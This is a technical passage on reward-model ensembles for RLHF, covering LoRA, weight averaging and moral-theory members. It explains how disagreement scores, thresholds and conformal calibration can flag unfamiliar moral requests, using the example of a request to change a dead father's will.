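Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, lets each member change how the backbone processes a text without storing a second copy of the backbone. Most of a language model's parameters are in large matrices. For a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, LoRA leaves $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\; A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times d},\; r \ll d.$$

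With $d = 4{,}096$ and $r = 16$, $W$ has about 16.8 million entries, while $A$ and $B$ together have about 131,000. For each member, the developer trains only $A$ and $B$, together called an adapter, and a head. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built five-member ensembles this way in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*. With a 7-billion-parameter backbone, they trained about 88 million parameters, 1.25% of the number trained in full fine-tuning.

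LoRA saves more memory than time. Each adapter changes the backbone's intermediate results, so a text must pass through the backbone once for every member, in both training and use. *RewardUQ* includes head-based methods on backbones of up to 32 billion parameters, but LoRA and dropout only on backbones of up to 4 billion, because they needed more computation.

At the start of training, $A$ is random and $B$ is zero, so $BA$ is zero for every member and all five begin with the same backbone. Zhai and colleagues found that such ensembles did not estimate uncertainty well and suspected that the members were too similar.

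The researchers reward the members for having different $A$ matrices. They stack the five matrices and consider the rank of the stack, which is the number of linearly independent rows. This ranges from the rank of one member, if all five are identical, to five times that, if they are completely different. Maximising rank directly is computationally intractable, so they use the nuclear norm instead, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values (the amounts by which it stretches space in different directions). They divide this by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so that the term does not reward large entries.

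Suppose an ensemble has five members with $r = 1$, so that each $A$ is a single row, and every row has length 1. If the rows are identical, the stack has one non-zero singular value, $\sqrt{5}$, and the ratio of the two norms is 1. If the rows are orthogonal, the stack has five singular values of 1, and the ratio is $5/\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. Training is designed to increase both this ratio and the probability that the ensemble assigns to the human choices.

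On a dialogue dataset with the 7-billion-parameter backbone, a single fully fine-tuned model chose the preferred answer 68.5% of the time, a plain LoRA ensemble 71.0%, and an ensemble with the diversity term 72.0%. On summaries, with a much smaller backbone, both kinds of ensemble reached 69.7%. Zhai and colleagues also report calibration errors, which measure how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies, of about 0.5 throughout. These figures are hard to interpret because, on the usual measure, a model that was right 70% of the time and always gave its choice a probability of 100% would have an error of only 0.3.

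As a language model trained to write highly scored summaries moved away from its original behaviour, the plain ensemble's spread rose quickly and then barely distinguished good summaries from those of an overtrained model. With the diversity term, the spread rose more gradually and kept distinguishing them. This is some evidence that the term helps detect text that has drifted from the training data, though a new moral question is unfamiliar in a different way.

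The term may not help as much with moral questions. Members with different matrices can still give the same scores, because different parts of the backbone's internal signal may carry the same information. A bigger concern is that Zhai and colleagues apply the training loss to the *average* of the members' scores. In the question about the lost book, an average gap of 1.5 between the scores for owning up and lying could come from two members with gaps of 1.5 each, or from one with a gap of 4 and another with a gap of −1. The loss is the same in both cases, so it doesn't train members to agree about familiar cases, and when they disagree about those, unfamiliar cases are harder to pick out. *RewardUQ* avoids this problem by computing each member's loss separately.

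### Full fine-tuning and separate pretraining

In full fine-tuning, each member gets its own copy of the backbone, and training can change all of it. Five members store 35 billion parameters, take five times as much compute to train as one reward model, and need five passes to score a case. A different random seed changes the head's starting weights and the order of the comparisons. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) also varied the learning rate and dropout rate slightly and started members from different checkpoints, which are states saved at an earlier stage of training.

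Bootstrap sampling gives the members different data. From $n$ comparisons the developer draws $n$ at random, putting each one back before drawing again, so some comparisons turn up several times and others not at all. The chance that a member's sample omits a particular comparison is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^n \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37.$$

If $k$ comparisons bear on a moral question, a member's bootstrap sample omits all of them with probability about $e^{-k}$, which is 37% for one comparison, 5% for three and 0.7% for five. Members trained on some of these comparisons may score the question differently from members trained on none, so bootstrapping tends to produce disagreement on questions that few comparisons address.

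Resampling helps less when the data contain no relevant comparisons. If no comparison concerns decisions made on behalf of someone who has died, every member's sample lacks them. Resampling can then cause disagreement only indirectly, by changing the mix of other cases, such as promises and thefts, from which the members extrapolate. It also leaves each member with only about 63% of the distinct comparisons, which may make the member less accurate. *RewardUQ* lists Gleave and Irving among the researchers who resampled their data, and they still suspected that their ensemble members were too similar.

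Members of a finetune ensemble start from the same pretrained model and differ only in the seeds or samples used for full fine-tuning. Members of a pretrain ensemble come from separate pretraining runs with different seeds. To compare the two, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The seed determined the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each version five times per task, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. A five-member finetune ensemble uses all five fine-tuned models from one version, while a pretrain ensemble uses one from each version.

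Both kinds of ensemble take the same memory and time to score a case, so a pretrain ensemble needs extra compute only for pretraining. Its members also disagree more on unfamiliar outputs. Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 of their pretrained models, so other developers can build pretrain ensembles without doing the pretraining themselves, but the largest of these models is small by current standards. The models also share an architecture and a source of text, so a bias in that text could affect all of them. Members drawn from different model families would have less in common.

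| Construction, with five members | What differs | Parameters trained | Parameters stored | Backbone passes per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout on the embedding | Which units are off | 7 billion, in one model | 7 billion | 1 |
| MLP heads | The heads | 2.7 million | 7.003 billion | 1 |
| LoRA adapters | The adapters and heads | About 88 million | About 7.1 billion | 5 |
| Full fine-tuning | Potentially all weights, after a shared start | 35 billion | 35 billion | 5 |
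| Separate pretraining | All weights, from the beginning | 35 billion, in pretraining and again in fine-tuning | 35 billion | 5 |

### Averaging the members' weights

Running five full models takes a lot of compute, so Ramé and colleagues merge them into one. Their method, weight averaged reward models (WARM), fine-tunes several reward models from the same pretrained model and averages each parameter across them. An ensemble of $k$ models with $p$ parameters each needs $kp$ parameters, whereas a weight-averaged model needs only $p$ (*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, 2024).

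It may seem surprising that the merged model works at all. Fine-tuning usually moves the parameters $\phi$ only a short distance from their shared starting point $\phi_0$, and over short distances the score is close to linear in the parameters:

$$r_\phi(x) \approx r_{\phi_0}(x) + \nabla r_{\phi_0}(x) \cdot (\phi - \phi_0).$$

To the extent that this approximation holds, averaging the models' parameters gives the same result as averaging their scores. It fails for models that start far apart. According to Ramé and colleagues, parameter averaging depends on shared pretraining and does not work for weights trained from scratch, even from the same random starting point. A developer therefore cannot use it to merge a pretrain ensemble, whose members were pretrained separately.

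The merged model can give a better reward than a single model. Ramé and colleagues trained two language models to write summaries, one using a WARM reward and the other using a single reward model. The WARM-trained model won 79.4% of comparisons between them. The same large language model that had labelled the training data judged these comparisons, so the figure does not directly measure human preferences.

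When the researchers swapped a quarter of the training labels, WARM fitted fewer of the false ones than an ordinary ensemble did. They explain this with a simplified two-layer model in which each training run learns a given feature with probability $p$. An ordinary ensemble averages scores, which gives the feature a weight proportional to $p$, while WARM averages parameters, which gives it a weight proportional to $p^2$. A feature that one run in five learns is therefore scaled by 0.2 in an ordinary ensemble and by 0.04 in WARM.

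But features that only some runs learn also cause disagreement. Suppose four members have learned to mark down deception and one has learned to mark down impersonation. In the case of the will, an ordinary ensemble's scores would spread out. WARM reduces the odd member's influence and returns a single score, so there is no disagreement to measure. The developer could use the merged model for the reward and keep the original members to measure the spread, but running them would bring back the overhead that WARM was meant to avoid.

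### A comparison of four methods

*RewardUQ* compares 20 MLP heads, eight LoRA adapters, 20 dropout masks and a Bayesian linear head, which is a single head with a probability distribution over its weights. The dropout method fine-tunes a language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward head. It calculates the reward from how much more probable an answer is under the fine-tuned model than under the original, so scoring a case requires both models.

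The backbones come from two families, Qwen3 and Skywork-Reward-V2. Qwen3 models are general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which have 0.6 to 8 billion, are Qwen3 models trained further on about 26 million preference pairs. The researchers chose their settings using UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 training comparisons, and repeated the training on two other datasets. They tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models that covers chat, safety and reasoning.

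Each method gives an answer a score $r$ and an uncertainty $u$, which define an interval from $r - \beta u$ to $r + \beta u$. $\beta$ is 2 for the MLP heads and dropout. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two answers do not overlap. In the case of the will, the answer that approves the change scored 1.8 and the one that declines scored −0.7. If $u$ is 0.5 for both, the intervals run from 0.8 to 2.8 and from −1.7 to 0.3, so the prediction is confident. If $u$ is 0.8 for both, they run from 0.2 to 3.4 and from −2.3 to 0.9, so they overlap and the prediction is not confident.

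The confident-true rate, $CT$, is the fraction of all comparisons that the model gets right with confidence. The confident-false rate, $CF$, is the fraction that it gets wrong with confidence. If $w$ is the model's overall accuracy, the ranking score is

$$RS_\alpha = \frac{CT}{w + \alpha(1 - w)} - \frac{CF}{(1 - w) + \alpha w}.$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the score depends only on how often the model is confident when it is right and when it is wrong, regardless of its accuracy. With $\alpha = 1$, the score is $CT - CF$. The researchers chose 0.2 as a compromise.

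Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, and is confident about 50 of those 80 and 5 of the 20 it gets wrong. Its ranking score is $0.50/0.84 - 0.05/0.36 \approx 0.46$. If its uncertainty were zero everywhere, it would be confident about every comparison and would still score about 0.40. A good ranking score can therefore come largely from accuracy, so it doesn't prove that the uncertainty estimates are useful.

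The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings, but the MLP heads beat it after training on UltraFeedback. Methods with a frozen backbone did much better when starting from Skywork than from Qwen3. With Qwen3, they did worse than LoRA and dropout, which can adapt the backbone to the task. The ranking score improved less and less as models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the error in the MLP heads' confidence bounds also rose sharply.

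A developer who wants to detect unfamiliar moral cases may not want to start from Skywork, despite its better results, because a Skywork backbone adds 26 million preference pairs to the comparisons the developer has to search when testing for novelty. If some of those pairs concern obligations to the dead, the members' agreement on that topic might be warranted, even though the developer thought the topic was missing from the training data.

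*RewardUQ* does not cover fully fine-tuned or separately pretrained ensembles, and it does not test the effect of using the uncertainty estimates while training a language model. Its tests also don't separate familiar moral topics from unfamiliar ones. The results can help developers choose a starting model and settings, but they don't show which method would be most likely to flag the request about the will.

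### Members that represent moral theories

Some researchers make members differ by training each one on a different moral theory. In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) fine-tuned three copies of the language model DeBERTa, one each on the parts of the ETHICS dataset about utilitarianism, deontology (the ethics of duties) and virtue. They wanted a system that could act sensibly without knowing which theory is correct, so they combined the models using a method from philosophy called maximising expected choiceworthiness.

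Choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours an action. The method divides each theory's choiceworthiness scores by their standard deviation to put them on a common scale, multiplies them by the credence in that theory, and adds up the results for each action. For a theory that only ranks actions, an action's score is the number of actions ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. Takeshita and colleagues gave the three theories equal credence, citing a survey in which roughly a third of philosophers supported each.

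They calculated the standard deviation from the actions under consideration, because a representative set of actions is hard to choose. When there are only two actions and a theory scores them $a$ and $b$, the standard deviation is $|a - b|/2$, so dividing the scores by it always leaves a gap of 2. A theory that slightly favors lying to the dying father then counts as much as one that strongly condemns it. With equal credences, the method becomes a majority vote, and, leaving ties aside, the theories can only agree unanimously or split two to one.

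Unlike the members of an ordinary ensemble, these models can also disagree because their theories conflict. The utilitarian model might favour the lie because it comforts the father, while the deontological model rejects it because it is a lie. More training data would not remove this disagreement and might make it more reliable, since each model would represent its theory better. The three models started from the same pretrained model, so they could also agree about the will because they all extrapolate badly.

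The training data weaken the link between the models and the theories. Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge that the people who wrote the examples were not specialists, and that the utilitarian data concern the well-being of the person described rather than that of everyone affected. Some disagreements between the models may therefore come from differences between the datasets rather than a conflict between the theories.

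In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), Ecoffet and Lehman apply a similar approach to reinforcement-learning agents. They evaluate the agent's actions under each moral theory and combine the evaluations by voting. Here too, disagreement indicates a conflict between theories, which can arise even in a familiar situation.

A developer who wanted to detect both kinds of problem could train several models for each theory. If the utilitarian models disagreed among themselves about the will, the utilitarian training data probably did not settle the case. If they agreed with one another but disagreed with the deontological models, the cause would more likely be a conflict between the theories.

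## Turning disagreement into a score and a threshold

The developer needs a measure of how much the ensemble's members disagree on each case, and a threshold above which the system treats the case as unfamiliar. The standard deviation of the members' scores, the obvious measure, can be large even when all the members favour the same answer by nearly the same amount.

### Four scores

Let member $k$ of an ensemble with $K$ members give answer $y$ to prompt $x$ the reward $r_k(x, y)$, and let $\bar r(x, y)$ be the average. *RewardUQ* measures uncertainty in its ensembles of heads with the standard deviation

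$$u(x,y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y) - \bar r(x,y)\big)^2}.$$

The other three scores need a second answer $y'$ to the same prompt. The margin of member $k$ is $m_k = r_k(x,y) - r_k(x,y')$, and putting the margins into the same formula gives the standard deviation of the margin. The sigmoid turns each margin into $q_k = \sigma(m_k)$, the probability that a judge prefers $y$, so the developer can also use the variance of the $q_k$. The fourth score is mutual information,

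$$I = H(\bar q) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(q_k), \qquad H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q),$$

where $\bar q$ is the average probability. $H$ is entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable a choice between two answers is. It is 1 when $q$ is 0.5 and 0 when $q$ is 0 or 1. Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members. In medicine, *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) uses this score, with five image classifiers, to decide which scans a program should not triage by itself.

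Different disagreement scores can rank the same cases differently. Suppose two members have margins of 4 and 8 on one case, and −1 and 1 on another. The standard deviation of the margins is 2.8 on the first case and 1.4 on the second. But on the first case both members give the same answer a probability above 98%, while on the second they choose different answers. A developer who only needs to choose between answers should therefore compare probabilities. If the members' outputs will serve as rewards in training, the gap between 4 and 8 matters too.

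Mutual information gives more weight than variance does to differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. Two members with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60 have the same variance as two with 0.01 and 0.11, but the mutual information is 0.007 bits for the first pair and 0.037 bits for the second. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) derives both scores from a single decomposition of expected loss. Squared error gives variance and logarithmic loss gives mutual information, so the choice between them depends on which errors the developer considers worse. Mutual information may suit moral cases in which nearly all members reject an act and one gives it some chance of approval.

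### A constant that training leaves free

Each member's scores contain an arbitrary constant that does not affect the Bradley–Terry loss. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this constant can differ between prompts as well as between members. In this invented example, the members have different constants but nearly the same margins.

| Member | Score for answer A | Score for answer B | Margin | Probability that a judge prefers A |
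|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| 3 | −1.2 | −2.1 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| Standard deviation | 2.37 | 2.34 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

An alarm based on the raw spread of 2.37 on answer A would probably go off, even though the members agree almost perfectly about the choice. Nearly all of that spread comes from the constants, which cancel in the margin.

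Confidence bounds built from raw spreads have the same problem. *RewardUQ* calculates the lowest plausible probability that a judge prefers answer A from the lower bound on A's reward and the upper bound on B's. It calculates the highest from A's upper bound and B's lower bound. If the bounds lie two standard deviations from each answer's average reward, the probability could be anywhere from 0.0002 to 0.99997, even though every member's estimate is between 0.71 and 0.75.

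Taking the minimum or the median of the members' scores doesn't help, because each reflects only one member's preferences. For both answers, the minimum is member 3's score and the median is member 1's.

The remedy is the centring term already described, a small multiple of $\big(r_k(x,y^+) + r_k(x,y^-)\big)^2$ that the developer adds to each member's loss. If training brought the sum of the two scores to exactly zero for every member in the example and left the margins unchanged, the scores for answer A would be 0.50, 0.45, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.45. Their standard deviation would be about 0.045, half that of the margins. Anyone implementing this should check the sign, because Eisenstein and colleagues print the term with a plus in an objective they maximise, which would push the sums away from zero. *RewardUQ* correctly puts it in a loss to be minimised.

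The centring term acts only on prompts in the training data. The members' constants can still drift apart on the request to approve a change to the dead father's will, so the spread of the margins is the safer score. The drift might itself be a sign that a prompt is new, because training held the constants together on familiar prompts. This is a conjecture, and an unusually long prompt might also make the constants drift apart.

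The result also depends on which second answer the developer picks. If both answers decline to approve the change in slightly different words, every member's margin will be close to zero and the request will look familiar. The developer should compare answers that make different moral choices, such as one that approves the change and one that declines to.

Models trained on ratings of single items have no free constant, and Eisenstein and colleagues note that developers can combine these models' scores without adjustment. An ensemble trained on moral ratings with a fixed scale can therefore use the plain standard deviation.

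### Three cases in bits

The next table applies mutual information to three of the requests about the father. The probabilities are invented, and each is one member's estimate of the chance that a judge prefers the answer that does what the family asks.

| Case | Members' probabilities | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested: the lie to the dying father | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
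| Novel: the change to the will | 0.95, 0.05, 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Novel, with a shared error: the vote at the meeting | 0.97, 0.97, 0.97, 0.97, 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |

In the case of the will, the first two members each have an entropy of 0.29 bits, the next two each have 0.47, and the last has 1. Their average is 0.50, and subtracting it from the 1 bit of entropy in the average prediction leaves 0.50. *JUCAL* (2026), a method for calibrating ensembles, also distinguishes members that are all uncertain from members that confidently give different answers.

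In the vote case, every member wrongly treats the request like one for a toast. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) proves that its disagreement score is zero whenever the members make identical predictions, whatever they predict. Mutual information is also zero in that situation, because the average of identical predictions has the same entropy as each of them.

A novel case can also produce the numbers in the first row. If every member of the ensemble predicts 0.5 for an unfamiliar request, mutual information is zero, and the request looks like a contested case. A second alarm for average predictions near 0.5 would catch it, but a reviewer would still have to work out whether the judges had disagreed about such cases or had never judged any.

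A small ensemble tends to understate the spread of predictions, so *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) multiplies disagreement by $S/(S-1)$, where $S$ is the number of members. The factor is 2 for two members and 1.25 for five. This correction assumes that the members are independent and their predictions are close together, so it is only a rough guide for predictions as far apart as those about the will. A developer who always uses five members can ignore it, since it would multiply every score and the threshold by 1.25.

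The closest measurements on moral material come from single models. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used the entropy of a chat model's repeated verdicts on a story, on a scale from 0 to 1, to predict whether rewriting the story would change the verdict. The predicted chance of a change was 15–25% at an entropy of about 0.05 and 35–55% at an entropy of 0.4. This score is more like the average entropy in the table than mutual information, so it is better suited to finding ambiguous stories than novel ones.

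*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* measures the entropy of a model's choice both when the question's wording is fixed and when it is random. Subtracting the average fixed-wording entropy from the random-wording entropy gives the mutual information between wording and choice. A developer could calculate this for flagged cases to see whether changing the wording alone makes the predictions vary.

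### The dispute over the epistemic label

Researchers usually call mutual information epistemic uncertainty and average entropy aleatoric uncertainty. Alamri and colleagues argue that these labels depend on how the developer will use the ensemble. If the developer plans to deploy one member but hasn't decided which, the mutual information, 0.50 bits in the case of the will, measures uncertainty about which model will make the prediction and so counts as epistemic.

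If the developer deploys the average of all five members, that uncertainty disappears. The system predicts 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit, and the same 0.50 bits are now part of what researchers would ordinarily call aleatoric uncertainty. The expected loss is the same either way. Alamri and colleagues add that disagreement can even be desirable in a combined ensemble, where it counts as diversity.

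The argument applies to most reward ensembles because they combine their members' scores. One reply is that the five members are also five hypotheses about what judges would say, and averaging them doesn't reveal which is true. Either way, the score is the same number, and its name doesn't affect how well it separates novel cases from familiar ones.

A second objection does affect how a developer should use the score. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, challenges the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that more data would remove. In Young's example, all the training data come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips. A hidden bit determines the labels in a second region. A single example from the second region would reveal its labels, but no amount of data from the first region would.

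The dead father's will raises the same problem. A million more judgements about bicycles and hospital visits might not settle whether a program can approve something on a dead man's behalf, but a modest number of judgements about such programs could. A high disagreement score is therefore a reason to collect a different kind of data, since more of the same may not help.

Young also shows that the networks in an ensemble can come to agree without learning what they were missing. In a version of the example where labels in the second region match the hidden bit 90% of the time, the true mutual information is always 0.368 nats. Ensembles of eight small networks estimated it at an average of 0.231 nats early in training but only 0.00035 at the end, because training had led all the networks to the same hedged prediction.

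This collapse depends on training that repeatedly covers the uncertain question with different values of the hidden bit, so that hedging becomes the best policy. A reward ensemble trained once on a fixed set of comparisons is closer to Young's other example, which uses linear models with more weights than training examples. There the variance across members on a new input $x$ is

$$\alpha^2\,\lVert P_N x\rVert^2,$$

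where $P_N x$ is the part of the input that lies outside every direction in the training data, and $\alpha$ is the scale of the random starting weights. As with linear heads on a frozen backbone, the members disagree in directions that the data do not cover. But doubling $\alpha$ quadruples every variance without changing what any member has learned. Such a score can rank cases by unfamiliarity, while its absolute size partly reflects a training setting that the developer chose.

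Young's single-author preprint uses small, artificial experiments, but engineers give similar advice. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on neural networks that replace engineering simulations, notes that ensemble disagreement involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs and warns against treating the spread as a calibrated error interval. The developer therefore has to find out from real cases which levels of disagreement are unusual.

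### Setting a threshold from familiar cases

The simplest procedure starts with familiar comparisons that the developer kept out of training. Suppose there are 999 of them. The developer calculates a disagreement score for each, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold at the 950th. About 5% of new familiar cases should then score above it. The procedure requires no novel cases, and the developer may have few or none.

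A threshold is specific to the ensemble it was set for. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement about the next word falls as language models grow, roughly in proportion to $N^{-\gamma}$ for models with $N$ parameters. In the public model families they studied, $\gamma$ ranged from 0.118 to 0.200, so a tenfold increase in size would reduce disagreement by 24–37%. If reward models behave similarly, a developer who kept an old threshold after moving to a larger backbone would flag fewer cases even if the cases were no more familiar.

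Disagreement also varies by topic. The same study found more disagreement on specialised text, such as chess games and formal proofs, than on ordinary web pages. Within the familiar moral topics, judgements about conflicting promises may produce more disagreement than judgements about theft. With a single threshold, promises would then cause most of the false alarms. The developer could set a separate threshold for each topic, given enough held-out cases and a reliable way to assign new requests to topics.

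### Rare cases and the cost of mistakes

AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds, but a working system has to use one. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests are novel, and that the chosen threshold flags 70% of the novel requests and 5% of the familiar ones. The system then flags 565 requests, of which 70 are novel and 495 are familiar. Only 12% of the flags are correct, and the system misses 30 novel requests. The table compares this threshold with a higher and a lower one, again with invented detection rates.

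| Threshold | Novel cases caught | Familiar cases flagged | Total flags | Flags that are right | Novel cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 45% | 1% | 144 | 31% | 55 |
| Middle | 70% | 5% | 565 | 12% | 30 |
| Low | 85% | 15% | 1,570 | 5% | 15 |

The best threshold depends on what a flag triggers. The system could hold the answer until a person has reviewed it, which takes staff time and makes the family wait. It could ask the family a question first, or give a cautious answer, such as offering to collect what the father wrote about the house. It could also answer normally and queue the request for human judges, whose verdicts would go into the next round of training. During training, the developer can reduce the reward for answers the members disagree on.

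Suppose every flag leads to a review, each review costs one unit, and reviewers always recognise a novel case. If a miss costs 5 units, the high threshold is the cheapest of the three, at 419 units. If a miss costs 20, the middle threshold is cheapest, at 1,165. If a miss costs 100, the low threshold is cheapest, at 3,070. Moving from the middle to the low threshold adds 1,005 reviews and prevents 15 misses, so it is worthwhile only if a miss costs more than 67 units.

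More generally, the developer should flag a case when

$$P(\text{novel} \mid \text{score}) \times \text{cost of a miss} > \text{cost of a review}.$$

The developer should estimate the harm of a miss as an average over novel cases, including those the ensemble happens to get right. A family could lose its house if the system wrongly approves a change to a will, whereas a clumsy toast does little harm, so the developer might use a lower threshold for requests with legal or medical consequences. A system can also have two thresholds, a low one for adding a request to the judges' queue and a high one for holding the answer.

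The probability that a case is novel given its score is hard to estimate. The held-out familiar cases show how often familiar requests get high scores, but the developer also needs to know how common novel requests are and what scores they get. Reviewing a random sample of requests, including ones the system did not flag, gives only a rough estimate, because if one request in a hundred is novel, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten.

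### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration turns the procedure with 999 held-out cases into a formal statistical test. For a new case with disagreement score $s$, the developer calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration cases with a score of at least } s}{n + 1},$$

where $n$ is the number of held-out familiar cases, now called calibration cases. If 29 of the 999 calibration cases score at least as high as the request about the will, $p$ is $30/1{,}000 = 0.03$. A system that flags cases with $p \le 0.05$ would flag the request.

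The guarantee requires the new familiar case and the calibration cases to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. Under exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that its $p$ is 0.05 or less is at most 5%. This holds for any ensemble and any disagreement score, even poor ones.

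For the same reason, the guarantee does not ensure that the threshold catches novel cases. A score drawn at random would meet the guarantee while catching only 5% of them. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), which calibrates a novelty threshold for robots in a similar way, states that its guarantee applies only to familiar data. The developer still needs a test set of novel moral cases to measure how many the threshold catches.

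Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the 5% limit holds only on average over the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can give a higher rate of false flags on every future batch. With continuous scores and 99 calibration cases, the true rate has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points around 5%, which falls to about 0.7 points with 999 cases. The paper also offers adjusted $p$-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but these can make the test less likely to detect novel cases.

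The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can limit wasted reviews by controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected proportion of flagged cases that are familiar. To keep this rate at or below a chosen level $q$, the procedure sorts the $p$-values of $N$ cases from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th value is at most $kq/N$, and flags the first $k$ cases. Bates and colleagues prove that it controls the rate on average with conformal $p$-values, even though the $p$-values all depend on the same calibration set.

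A low false discovery rate is hard to achieve when novel moral cases are rare. If 100 of 10,000 requests are novel and the limit is 20%, flagging 50 requests requires a $p$-value of 0.001 or less for each. With 999 calibration cases, no $p$-value can be smaller than 0.001, so the procedure flags nothing unless at least 50 requests score higher than every calibration case. About ten familiar requests would do so by chance, so about 40 of the novel ones would have to as well.

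Conformal calibration can also put an interval around the reward itself. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) does this with a reward model that predicts a range of possible rewards. In the simplest version, the developer compares predicted rewards with known ones on labelled cases, finds the error size that about 90% of the predictions stay within, and extends each new prediction by that amount in both directions. Under exchangeability, at least 90% of the intervals will contain the true reward, averaged over all cases. The average can stay that high even if the intervals miss the true reward in every novel case. For example, if they cover 91% of 9,900 familiar cases and none of 100 novel cases, overall coverage is still just above 90%.

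Exchangeability fails when the distribution shifts. Users may begin to ask about different topics or write longer prompts, and then even familiar requests can exceed the threshold more or less often than planned. Training a language model against the ensemble also causes a shift, because every update changes the answers that the ensemble scores. Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026) observe in *Range-GRPO* that this shift can invalidate intervals calibrated on the original model's answers.

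They respond by giving more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the model's current answers. A classifier learns to tell the original answers from the current ones. If it was trained on equal numbers of each and gives a calibration case a probability $p_c$ of being current, that case has weight $p_c/(1-p_c)$. A case with a probability of 0.8 counts as four cases, and one with a probability of 0.2 counts as a quarter of a case.

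The new answer also gets a weight, attached to an infinite error. For intervals with 90% coverage, if this weight exceeds 10% of the total, the interval expands to cover the whole range of possible rewards. In principle, an answer unlike any calibration case would therefore get an interval too wide to be informative.

This method requires that the calibration data include every kind of case the model now produces, and that the relation between a case's features and its true reward stay the same. The request about the will fails the first requirement if no calibration case involves a decision on behalf of the dead. Lee and colleagues also reduce each case to a small set of features from a judge model, so that superficial differences don't distort the weights. If those features were the same for a toast in the father's voice and his vote at the company meeting, the vote would get an ordinary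 weight and an interval based on the errors on toasts.

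## Why members with a shared backbone make the same errors

A disagreement threshold can flag an unfamiliar case only if the ensemble's members disagree about it. If all five members score the father's vote at the company meeting as if it were another toast, their scores barely differ, and any threshold low enough to flag the vote would also flag most familiar requests. Members built from the same backbone are especially likely to share this kind of error because they all start with the same way of turning text into numbers.

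### Shared and individual error

Let $r^*$ be the score that would correctly predict what judges prefer. The score from member $k$ is then

$$r_k = r^* + b + d_k,$$

where $b$ is the part of the error that all members share and $d_k$ is the part peculiar to member $k$. Subtracting the members' average score gives

$$r_k - \bar r = d_k - \bar d.$$

The shared error cancels, so the standard deviation across members is the same whether $b$ is 0 or 10.

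Suppose $K$ members have errors with variance $s^2$ and correlation $\rho$. By the earlier formulas, the expected variance across members is $s^2(1-\rho)$, and the expected squared error of their average is $s^2\big(\rho + (1-\rho)/K\big)$. The table gives the square roots of both for $s = 1$.

| Members | Spread, $\rho = 0$ | Error of the average, $\rho = 0$ | Spread, $\rho = 0.9$ | Error of the average, $\rho = 0.9$ |
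|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

When the correlation between members' errors is 0.9, a developer who takes the spread as the size of the error underestimates it by a factor of three. Going from five members to a thousand hardly changes the spread or the error. More members do make the spread less noisy, but this only gives a more precise measurement of the part of the error that members don't share. If the individual errors follow a normal distribution, a variance estimated from five members has a standard error of about 70% of its value, compared with about 32% for 20 members.

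A related identity holds for any single case, whatever the correlation:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (r_k - r^*)^2 = (\bar r - r^*)^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (r_k - \bar r)^2.$$

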